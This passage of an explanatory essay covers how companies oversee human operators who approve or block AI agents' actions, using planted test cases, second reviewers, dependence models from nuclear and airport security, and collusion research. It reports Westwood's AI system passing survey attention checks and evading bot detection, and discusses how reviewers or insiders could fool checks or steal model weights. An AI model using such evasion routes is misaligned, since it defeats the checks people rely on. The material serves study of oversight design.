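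Some of these objections concern what happens to the data. A camera could detect closing eyes, sound a chime and store nothing. That would protect the operator's privacy, but a supervisor couldn't spot a pattern like the one in Tempe. For a test car on a public road, the danger to other people justifies keeping some footage for a short time and reviewing it on a fixed schedule. The software company has a weaker case for a camera, because its tool can hold an action while the operator rests and the company can check the decisions directly.

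The company should first try shorter sessions, regular breaks and feedback, the remedies Mackworth found in the 1940s. None of these involves filming the operator's face, but someone has to cover the queue during breaks, and an employer may prefer a webcam because it is cheaper than a second operator.

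## Testing operators with planted cases

The software company can check its operator's decisions directly by planting agent actions that it already knows should be allowed or blocked. If the operator blocks 16 of 20 planted harmful commands, the company can estimate that the operator recognizes about 80% of such commands, which it could not learn from a decision log or a camera.

### Building and hiding the cases

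An engineer first writes a set of commands, some harmful and some harmless but suspicious-looking, drawing on real incidents where possible. The company needs the harmless ones to measure false alarms. Two other engineers then judge each command separately, using only what an operator would see on the screen. If they disagree, the company drops the command, because it would be unfair to mark an operator wrong on it. This trial also helps the company tell whether an operator's mistakes come from the screen or the operator.

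The monitoring tool delivers the planted cases at random times in the ordinary queue. Operators should know that the company tests them, but not when. Someone outside their team keeps the list of answers, and can give an auditor a hash of the list before the test so that nobody can later reclassify an embarrassing miss.

Approving a planted command must do no damage. The tool can discard the command after the click or run it on a copy of the database filled with invented customers. An engineer should check that this safeguard works before every round, since Anthropic and Irregular also believed their test environment was sealed. Adding ten planted cases to 200 flags would also cut the time available for each from two minutes and 24 seconds to two minutes and 17 seconds.

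In its checklist, the EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections" of this kind and asks institutions to record how accurately and quickly operators respond. It adds that the testing must not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. A benefits office would therefore have to test an officer with an invented applicant, rather than put a real person's payment at risk.

After each planted case, the tool can show the operator the right answer and the reason for it. Operators rarely get this feedback in real work. If the operator blocks a real command, though, the message saying it was not a test must not imply that the command was harmless.

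### Same skill, different criterion

Suppose that, in the planted cases, the operator blocks 80 percent of harmful commands and 10 percent of harmless ones, while a colleague blocks 90 percent and 20 percent. Both have a sensitivity, or d′, of 2.12 (for the colleague, 1.28 − (−0.84)), so they are equally good at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. The colleague would look better if the company counted only harmful commands.

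They differ in their criterion, which the company can calculate from the same figures:

c = −½ × [z(share of harmful actions blocked) + z(share of harmless actions blocked)]

A positive c means a person is reluctant to block, and a negative c means they block readily. The operator's c is 0.22 and the colleague's is −0.22.

On a day with 10 harmful and 190 harmless flags, the colleague would stop one more harmful action than the operator and 19 more harmless ones. The colleague's criterion is better only if one miss is worse than 19 false alarms. The company should decide whether it is and tell them both. Training the operator to recognise harm would not help, because the two differ in how readily they stop an action, not in how well they recognise harm.

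The formula for d′ assumes that harmful and harmless cases vary equally in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) note that, in recent studies of visual inspection that varied how often targets appeared, a measure called d<sub>a</sub> worked better. It allows for unequal variation through a slope, s, which these studies put at 0.6:

d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(share of harmful actions blocked) − s × z(share of harmless actions blocked)]

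By this measure the colleague scores 2.17 and the operator 1.95, so whether they tie depends partly on the formula. A company shouldn't reassign anyone because of a gap that small. Reading commands also may not resemble inspecting images.

### Three hundred working days

Suppose an operator has caught all of n planted harmful cases. If the operator's true miss rate is p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

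(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. If an operator catches every harmful action in 30 cases, we can therefore claim that the operator misses fewer than 10 percent of harmful actions. To claim fewer than 1 percent, we need 300 cases without a miss.

At one planted case per working day, 30 cases take six weeks and 300 take 60 weeks. By then the agents, the tool and perhaps the operator will have changed. One miss would raise the number of cases needed for the 1 percent claim from 300 to about 475.

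Pooling ten operators' results would produce 300 cases in 30 days, but catching all of them would support the 1 percent claim only for the team's average. Each operator would face only 30 cases, and an operator who misses one harmful action in twenty has a 21 percent chance of catching 30 in a row.

Most operators will miss some cases, so the company will usually be estimating the share an operator catches. If an operator blocks 80 of 100 planted harmful commands, the estimate is 80 percent, accurate to within about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish this operator from one who catches 95 percent, but not from one who catches 85 percent.

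Anthropic recently ran a planted-case trial with paid coding testers who were overseeing an AI agent. The trial had more than 1,000 testers, enough to measure the group's refusal rate to within about two percentage points, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, which reveals very little about any individual. The heart sound experiment also used cases with known answers, but presented them in a laboratory instead of mixing them into clinical work.

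### Imaginary bombs in real bags

Airports have long tested security staff with software called threat image projection. It adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their hit rate.

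In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell screeners apart. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. They cite recommendations that reliability be at least 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, if the score has consequences for someone's job.

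Averaged over the four years, a screener had to see 125 projected images in six months for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. These numbers follow the Spearman–Brown formula, in which k is how many times longer the new test is:

new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If the software company's operators differed about as much as these screeners did, the company would need more than ten months to reach 0.8 at one planted case a day.

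The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled during the study, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The average hit rate had risen, leaving less room for good screeners to stand out. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become better at their jobs or had become familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

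The airport also ran covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of nearly 1,200 tests involving X-ray inspection of bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that the projected images measure a real skill. But screeners caught projected images more often than real items, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that a screener will catch 90 percent of real bombs.

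The difficulty of a covert test had a large effect on whether screeners passed it. With everything else at the baseline of Buser and colleagues' statistical model, an average screener would pass about 82 percent of the easiest tests, 61 percent of the medium ones and 35 percent of the hardest. The study also had no usable record of false alarms, because many rejected bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Buser and colleagues therefore could not tell whether a screener with a high pass rate was good at spotting planted items or rejected bags readily.

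The best-known American results are much worse. In 2015 ABC News reported that officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had failed 67 of 70 covert tests, according to officials briefed on the findings. In one test, an undercover agent set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake explosive on his back. John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the government was keeping the official results secret. According to The Washington Times (2015), Roth said that the testers were auditors without specialised training. He was responding to officials who had played down the failures by implying that the testers were experts in getting past security. He also said that the TSA's own covert tests had given very similar results, Defense Daily reported.

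If ABC's figure is right, the true detection rate was probably no higher than 12 percent, even allowing for chance in only 70 tests. But the figure can't be compared directly with the European 79 percent, because the American tests involved body scanners and pat-downs, while the European figure left out items hidden on a person. A covert test can also fail because of the equipment. *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), from the inspector general's office, describes earlier tests of checked baggage that exposed both human and technical failures, and reports that the TSA had no process for finding the cause of the technical ones.

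A test also improves nothing unless someone acts on the result. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that since 2015 TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities from covert tests to a new process for fixing them. The process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, Defense Daily reported.

Projected images also change how screeners behave. Experiments that Buser and colleagues cite show that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Much of this effect seems to be a shift in criterion, meaning that people become less willing to report a target. Airports use projected images partly to make threats seem less rare.

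The same thing could happen at the software company. Adding ten planted harmful commands a day to the ten real ones would raise the harmful share of the queue from 5 to 9.5 percent, and the operator might catch more of the real ones as a result. A company that planted cases for only one week a year would lose this benefit for the other 51 weeks. It would also overestimate how well its operators perform the rest of the year, because it would have tested them when harmful commands were most common.

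### Ann, Bob and the till

Planted cases can also give an operator a reason to check. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) uses economic theory to work out how an employer can motivate a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

In a 2010 version of the paper, Rahman introduces the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none.

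Suppose that Bob would need $1 to make up for the effort of counting, and Ann takes money one night in ten. Under Rahman's formula, she would pay $10 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about $1.11 for correctly reporting that all is well. If Bob always gave the same report without counting, he would earn $1 a night on average, whichever report he chose. If he counted, he would earn $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting his effort, so he would be indifferent between counting and not counting. Slightly higher payments would make counting the better choice.

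This avoids an endless series of monitors because Ann already knows the answer and can check Bob's herself. But it depends on several assumptions, some of which fit an AI operator badly.

Ann has to keep Bob from learning that she took the money. If a waiter saw her and told him, he could collect his pay without counting. Rahman acknowledges this weakness, and Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, also notes that the scheme is vulnerable to corruption. Strulovici studies a long chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. Honest monitoring is impossible there without unlimited rewards or punishments if the monitors have no ethical motives, investigations sometimes fail, and neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt deals. At the software company, the person who keeps the answer list would need some reason not to share it.

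The rewards also have to grow as the planted violations become rarer. If Ann took money one night in a thousand, she would have to pay the monitor $1,000 for catching it. Rahman assumes that people care only about their average earnings, but a real operator might dislike a wage that depended on a few rare cases. In the simple version of the model, a monitor who looks always learns the truth, but an operator can read a command carefully and still misjudge it.

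The most serious difficulty is that real violations also occur. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann takes nothing, Bob goes unpaid for honestly reporting the mismatch. This problem doesn't arise in Rahman's workplace version, because the worker there shirks only when the employer secretly asks him to. At the software company, real harmful commands arrive every day, and an operator under Ann's deal would lose money by blocking them. The company should therefore base any reward only on planted cases, both harmful and harmless. An operator who can't tell which cases are planted still has a reason to read everything.

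Operators wouldn't earn such a reward by blocking at random, although they can reach a respectable override rate that way. But one planted case a day gives only 20 results a month, and the airport data suggest that this is far too few to rank people fairly. It would be safer to use so few results for feedback and extra training.

### Did a person do the rating?

Rahman also mentions Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, where workers checking the quality of images occasionally receive one whose quality is already known. Companies that use human ratings to train AI models can check their raters in the same way. If raters have to choose the better of two answers from a model, the company can include pairs that experts have already judged, such as two answers about a medicine, one of which gives a dangerous dose, and stop using raters who often choose wrongly. When there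 is no settled answer, the company can measure how closely raters agree with a score such as Cohen's kappa. A low score may mean that raters were careless, or only that reasonable people prefer different answers.

Both checks assume that a person did the rating. Much of the recent evidence on whether this is true comes from online surveys, where people also do small paid tasks unsupervised. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that AI models threaten the promise of "100% human" answers on which survey platforms rely. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 finding that 34.3 percent of a sample from the survey platform Prolific reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. The share among raters may be quite different, but raters have the same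 tools and a similar reason to save time.

Westwood built an AI system that completes surveys by itself and gave it 20 standard attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. It answered each one 300 times and made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. It also nearly always avoided detection on questions designed to catch AI.

A correct answer to a known-answer question is therefore poor evidence that a person gave it. Raters who use AI could even score higher. A capable model would probably spot the dangerous dose, and two raters who copied the same model's verdicts would agree perfectly. The company would then mistake one model's output for two human opinions, and that model might have the same blind spots as the model in training.

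Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood overstates the danger, because passing isolated checks is much easier than going undetected on a managed platform, which tracks people's identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can reproduce the result. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also with Prolific employees among its authors, that found no such infiltration yet. Some apparent bots turn out to be people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts how a researcher traced suspicious answers to people abroad who spoke little English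 and filled in surveys for money.

Westwood's experiment is strong evidence that these checks can't rule out AI, but it doesn't show how often AI is answering. A company that advertises human ratings still needs better evidence than a high score on known-answer questions. Identity checks would help establish who owns an account, but not who or what did the work. The company could have raters do a sample of their work on supervised computers without AI tools, then compare the results with their usual work. A large difference would justify asking questions, though nerves or an unfamiliar room might also explain it.

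The EDPS recommends periodically testing operators' decisions without the automated system's support. At the software company, this would show what the operator can do alone. If the operator normally asks a chatbot to read each command, the company may be happy with the results, but it should test the chatbot as well.

### Tests that operators recognise

The main objection to planted cases is that operators may learn to spot them and be careful only with those. Some evidence for this comes from airports. In research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at one airport thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, and other research found that screeners sometimes recognised the images because they looked artificial. The airport in the 2015–2019 study replaced at least 10 percent of its images every year, but the average hit rate still rose.

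A company can test whether its operators can tell planted cases from real ones. Every few months, it could show them old flags, half of them planted, and ask which were planted. If they do no better than chance, they probably can't recognise the tests during a shift either. If they are right 70 percent of the time, the company should replace the cases and treat its earlier hit rates as too high. Misses are still informative when tests are easy to recognise, because an operator who misses an obvious planted case is probably missing real ones.

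The company can also have a different team build a few cases that are more realistic, much as airports use covert tests alongside projected images. If operators catch 90 percent of the usual cases but only 60 percent of the new team's, their score on the usual cases is a poor estimate of how much real harm they catch. That score may still be useful for comparing operators or noticing a decline.

Even a perfectly disguised test covers only the failures that someone thought of. Suppose the company's planted cases cover the kinds of harmful action that make up 80 percent of those its agents take. If the operator misses 5 percent of these and 60 percent of the rest, the overall miss rate is 16 percent, and planting more cases of the same kinds would not reveal it.

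Choosing the cases therefore deserves as much attention as counting them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) criticised the two TSA offices that ran covert tests for not fully documenting why they chose particular threats and screening activities. The software company could write down why it chose its cases and ask people who don't know the monitoring tool's rules to invent some of them.

The company could also plant both familiar and new kinds of harmful command. Sterchi and colleagues used this design to test 31 security officers on prohibited items, half of which were familiar from training and half new. An operator who catches nearly all the familiar kinds but few of the new ones has probably learned a list of known kinds. A kind is new only the first time an operator sees it, so the company should report results from first appearances separately.

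The 3/n rule also applies only to harmful actions like those in the test. After 300 planted cases without a miss, the company can say that its operator misses fewer than 1 percent of such actions. It should publish that figure with a general description of the kinds of cases it tested, without revealing the cases.

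## Adding a second reviewer

Planted cases may show the software company that its operator misses a fifth of harmful commands, but they don't stop real ones from getting through. A second reviewer might catch some of those. How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two people miss the same commands and on what happens when they disagree.

### Four arrangements

Under two-person authorisation, an action can't go ahead until two people approve it. Staff who handle nuclear weapons routinely work under such a rule, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person version (Bunn 2004, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*). One refusal stops the action, so nobody has to compare opinions or settle a disagreement. Anthropic's two-party approval for access to model weights works on the same principle. The rule prevents one person from acting alone, but both people can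 approve a request without examining it.

In independent double review, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and someone then compares the answers. The EDPS recommends this for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, such as disciplinary proceedings. It also asks institutions to write down how they break ties, to escalate to senior management where necessary, and to record how often operators agree.

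In a sampled recheck, a second reviewer decides a sample of the operator's finished cases themselves and compares their answers with the operator's. An engineer who knows the system can settle any differences. The recheck comes too late to stop the sampled actions, but either colleagues or outside auditors can do it.

Finally, an AI system can check the human by comparing its own verdict with the operator's decision. The company then has to decide whose verdict prevails when they disagree. If the operator can dismiss the AI's objections, a careless operator may dismiss them all. If the AI can block actions, someone needs the power to approve harmless actions that it blocks. The EDPS asks for disagreements between an operator and a highly confident automated system to follow the same escalation procedure as disagreements between two operators.

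### How much two reviewers catch

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of harmful actions, and the company blocks an action if either reviewer objects. If their errors are independent, both will miss 4 percent of harmful actions (0.2 × 0.2). If ten harmful actions are flagged each day, the company would miss an average of two every five days, instead of two a day with one reviewer.

Usually, though, an action that fools one reviewer is more likely than average to fool the other. One measure of this dependence is the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same actions. If each misses a share p,

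P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer has a miss rate of 0.2 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.08, or 12 percent, of problems. The second reviewer then removes 40 percent of the first reviewer's misses, rather than the 80 percent expected if their misses were independent.

Two reviewers can make the same errors without any contact. Suppose three quarters of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each reviewer misses 5 percent of these and 65 percent of the rest, or 20 percent overall. Even in separate buildings, they will both miss the same harmful action nearly 11 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between their misses. Separating them prevents copying, but the company also needs reviewers who find different things difficult, such as a database engineer and a security analyst.

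The rule for disagreements matters as much as the correlation. If both reviewers had to agree to block an action, two independent reviewers would let through 36 percent of harmful actions, far more than one working alone. If either could block an action, they would stop more harmless ones. If each stopped 10 percent of the day's 190 harmless actions, together they would stop about 36, compared with 19 for one reviewer.

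The company could send disagreements to a third person. If that person is as good as the other two and makes errors independently of them, the company would miss about 10 percent of harmful actions and stop only about five harmless ones a day. But the third person would have to settle about 37 disagreements a day. Whether this is better than blocking whenever either reviewer objects depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

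### Dependence in nuclear plants

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to quantify this problem. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The final version appeared in 1983. Analysts who use THERP choose one of five levels of dependence between two tasks, based on how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time.

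Each level has its own equation for the chance that someone fails at a task after a failure at the one before. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five fit one formula:

P(second fails | first failed) = k + d × (1 − k)

Here k is the chance of failing at the second task if the two are independent, and d is the degree of dependence. For two reviewers who each miss 20 percent of harmful actions, the levels give these results:

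| Level of dependence | d | Second misses, if the first has | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When both reviewers have the same miss rate, d equals the correlation ρ, so high dependence gives the same 12 percent as before. In the table, an analyst who chooses high rather than moderate dependence gets nearly twice as many misses, and reasonable people could disagree about which level fits colleagues who had the same training.

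Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann's handbook gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated some values from student operators who started up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 percent. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so a company can't use the results to predict how alike two reviewers' errors will be. The results do suggest that one standard figure won't fit every pair of tasks.

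In newer guidance, the NRC has analysts first identify what connects two failures. They calculate a probability only if the failures are neither independent nor completely dependent. A company can do the same with its reviewers by listing what they share, such as a screen, a training course, a manager or a deadline.

The company could also measure how correlated the two reviewers' misses are by giving both reviewers the same planted cases. If each missed 20 of 100 harmful commands and both missed 12 of the same ones, the estimated correlation would be 0.5. But with only 100 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 0.7. The second reviewer would catch about 56 percent of the first reviewer's misses at a correlation of 0.3 but only 24 percent at 0.7, so the company would need more cases to know how much the second reviewer helps.

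### Two people, one recommendation

Reviewers who see the same AI recommendation share a source of error. Suppose the monitoring tool gives a misleadingly low risk score to 20 percent of the harmful actions it holds for review. Each reviewer misses 60 percent of these and 10 percent of the others, or 20 percent overall. If the reviewers share no other source of error, 8 percent of the harmful actions get past both, twice the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent. Among the actions with misleading scores, 36 percent get past both.

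A more experienced second reviewer may not solve this, since wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The EDPS also warns that people tend to defer to a system's apparent expertise when the data are complex, which could affect both reviewers.

The company can hide the tool's score from one reviewer. If that reviewer still misses 20 percent of harmful actions, whatever score the tool gives, the share that both reviewers miss falls from 8 percent to 4 percent. The change may be worth making even if the reviewer does worse without the score. At a miss rate of 30 percent, both would miss 6 percent. The company can show the score after the reviewer has answered, provided that it keeps the original answer and treats any change of mind as a disagreement to examine.

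### What Article 14(5) requires

The AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face. *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the other duties for high-risk systems, the rule doesn't apply yet.

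Both people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so either can stop a wrong one. Two reviewers who each wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches would both confirm 4 percent of them if their errors were independent, and 12 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. The rule is meant to protect people from incorrect matches and does not help find matches the system missed.

Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match separately, but their judgments could still be far from independent. Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may belong to one organisation or several, and one may be the person operating the system. The article also doesn't say that either person must work without seeing the system's confidence score. People may use such help poorly. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching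 task* (2024) describes people comparing faces with an automated aid as "highly inefficient" at combining its advice with their own judgment. The experiment didn't test pairs of reviewers, so it can't show how often two people would confirm the same wrong match.

The two-person requirement also has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. They apply where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, so a police force can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff. The exceptions may make sense when waiting for another person would put someone in danger. But a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, so a law that removes the second check should require some other protection.

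### Double checks in hospitals and breast screening

Second checks easily lose their independence in practice. Human Reliability (2024), a human factors consultancy, summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues of hospital nurses who had to double-check medicines. The nurses complied with the policy more than 90 percent of the time, but they checked independently in only 1 percent of administrations. The researchers found no significant association between mandatory double checks and medication errors. Because so few of the checks were independent, this result is poor evidence about whether independent checking works. The study is strong evidence, however, that two signatures don't show that two people judged independently.

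Human Reliability also describes focus groups in which intensive care nurses named the obstacles they faced: ward layouts that made it hard to find a colleague, limitations of the computer systems, workload, and complacency from repeating the same check. A second reviewer at the software company would need protected time and software that hides the first answer. Otherwise, the company may end up with the same kind of check.

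Breast screening comes closer to real double reading. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system all read the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as the two radiologists. Because all the readers assessed the same images, differences between groups of patients can't explain the result. But the comparison included only cancers diagnosed after screening, so it couldn't reveal those that every reader had missed.

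In the MASAI trial, also in Sweden, Lång and colleagues randomly assigned women either to standard double reading or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. In results published in 2023, the AI-supported group had a similar cancer detection rate with much less reading work. This is good evidence for the whole arrangement, but it doesn't isolate the value of an independent AI reader, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks.

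Both studies support replacing some human reading with a well-tested AI in screening, but they offer less support for using an AI to review agent actions. Screening programmes look for a defined disease and can follow up patients to find out who had it, whereas a harmful command may be of a kind nobody has seen before.

### Sagan's extra guards

A second reviewer can also change how the first one works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. One guard might help the attackers and undermine the others' work, guards might rely on one another to do the job, and an organisation that felt safer might take more risks.

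Bunn's reply gives the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking, in which people do less because others share the task. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If their failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84 percent effective, three are 83 percent, four are 76 percent (hardly better than one), and six are zero percent.

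Bunn accepts that guards affect one another but objects that the result depends on an assumption for which there are no public data. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the combined figure rises to about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5 percent, it approaches 100 percent and stays there over a wide range. More colleagues could also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn argues that a larger force might stand and fight.

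In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that these effects could outweigh the benefits of extra guards, but not whether they do at a real site. Bunn proposes collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, though guards know when an exercise is happening and may shirk less than usual.

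The same calculation can be used to find how much shirking would cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, each reviewer's miss rate would have to rise from 20 to about 45 percent before the pair did no better than one careful person. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a rise to only 31 percent would be enough. An operator who stops looking things up because a colleague will also see the case might easily reach that rate.

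*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments on this kind of shirking among people who monitor machines. Participants cross-checked an automated system alone or with a partner while also doing other tasks. Some of those with partners expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected individual feedback. According to the paper's subtitle, four eyes see no more than two "if everyone turns a blind eye". The software company could test this directly by using planted cases to record each person's hit rate with and without a second reviewer. It could also tell reviewers that it records their individual rates.

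Reviewers may also defer to one another. A junior reviewer who sees that a senior colleague has approved a command may approve it too, either out of trust or to avoid an argument. If the junior always does this, the second review catches nothing more and the company still misses 20 percent. The software should therefore record both answers before revealing either. The senior reviewer should not break ties, because the junior would then learn that objecting changes nothing.

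### Collusion

Everything so far assumes that both reviewers want to stop harmful actions, but they could also agree to let one through. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) analyses an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the worker would pay to hide, and can conceal it but not invent it. The employer can prevent a deal by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay for silence. This makes supervision more expensive, and the employer may be unable to match an outsider who offers a very large sum for a copy of a model's weights.

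Laboratory experiments also give reason for caution. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (2011), Schickora compared individuals with pairs in a bribery game and found that requiring two people to decide together increased corruption. The pairs' messages showed the desire for profit prevailing over concern for others. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi paid pairs when their privately rolled dice matched. The pairs reported far more matches than chance could explain, especially when both partners gained equally. Participants in such games risk neither their job nor prosecution, so the results don't show that approvers at a real company would collude. But they are a reason not to assume that a second person will keep the first honest.

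Two-person authorisation can still make theft much harder. Suppose 50 employees can approve access to a model's weights, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being willing to steal them. There is a 39 percent chance that at least one is willing, but only a 9 percent chance that at least two are. Those two would also have to find each other and arrange to handle the same request. The company can make this harder by assigning the second approver at random from another team, instead of letting the requester choose. It should also give fewer people access. With ten employees, the chance that at least two are willing falls to about 0.4 percent.

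The second approver also needs enough information to refuse a request. If the only reason given is "weights needed for testing", an honest approver has little to check. A better request would include which files the person needs, where the files will go and for how long, so that the approver can confirm the purpose with someone other than the requester.

### An AI as the second reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift and can look at all 200 flags, but it can still repeat the operator's or the monitoring tool's errors. If the alert leaves out the table's name and the reviewer reads only the alert, it is no more likely than the operator to learn that the table holds customer records. If the reviewer uses the same underlying model as the monitoring tool, it may give the same misleadingly low scores. And if the company trained it on the operator's past approvals,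 it may have learned to approve whatever the operator usually misses.

A second reviewer with high overall accuracy may still miss the same harmful actions as the operator. Suppose the operator misses 20 percent of harmful actions, and the company can add one of two AI reviewers. One misses only 10 percent, but the operator misses all of these too, so 10 percent still get through. The other misses 30 percent of the actions the operator catches and 30 percent of those the operator misses, so only 6 percent get through. The less accurate AI is the better second reviewer, as long as it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

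The company should therefore test a candidate on planted cases that its operators have already missed. If an operator missed 20 of 100, the test measures how many of those 20 the AI catches. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, so the company may need to combine misses from several operators. It should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a new version may be more accurate overall but catch fewer of the actions that people miss.

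Buying the second model from a different developer may help, but both models may have been trained on much of the same text. Giving the second model different evidence from the operator adds independence more directly. For example, it could read the database's own records while the operator reads the alert. Each should judge the action before seeing the other's decision or reasons.

Some facts are in neither the alert nor the database. If nobody has recorded whether the developer wants the customer table deleted, both the operator and the AI can only guess. The company would learn more by asking the developer.

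## Checking operators' motives and loyalty

The developer can say whether the customer table should be deleted, but nobody can say with the same authority whether the operator who approved the deletion meant well. A disloyal operator can do the job perfectly for years and misuse it once, and a loyal operator may still miss a fifth of harmful commands, which lets two through every day.

Planted cases don't help much in checking an operator's loyalty, because a saboteur chooses which harmful command to let through. Even a long record of catching planted cases predicts the operator's next decision only if the operator treats all harmful commands alike.

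The bad approval is also weak evidence that the operator meant harm. Suppose one operator in 1,000 wants the customer records destroyed and would certainly approve the deletion, while the others would approve it by mistake 20 percent of the time. The approval then raises the chance that this operator wanted the records destroyed from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

### Why someone might approve the deletion

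The operator might want to hurt the company (malice) or be acting under a threat (coercion). They might gain from the approval, either through a bribe or because they can go home once the queue is empty (self-interest). Or they might be obeying a manager who has made it clear that nobody should hold up clean-up jobs.

These motives need different responses. A background check might turn up an earlier fraud, but a threat can begin long after hiring. A person under threat needs a safe place to ask for help. Changing how the company pays people can remove some self-interested reasons to approve.

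An operator who approves a harmful action on a manager's instructions is loyal to the employer but lacks what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. An employer that hires and promotes for loyalty to itself may end up with operators who are less willing to protect the people the system affects.

### Fair and unfair advice

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each played an employer or a lender and chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked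 applicants who had done more sums or repaid more.

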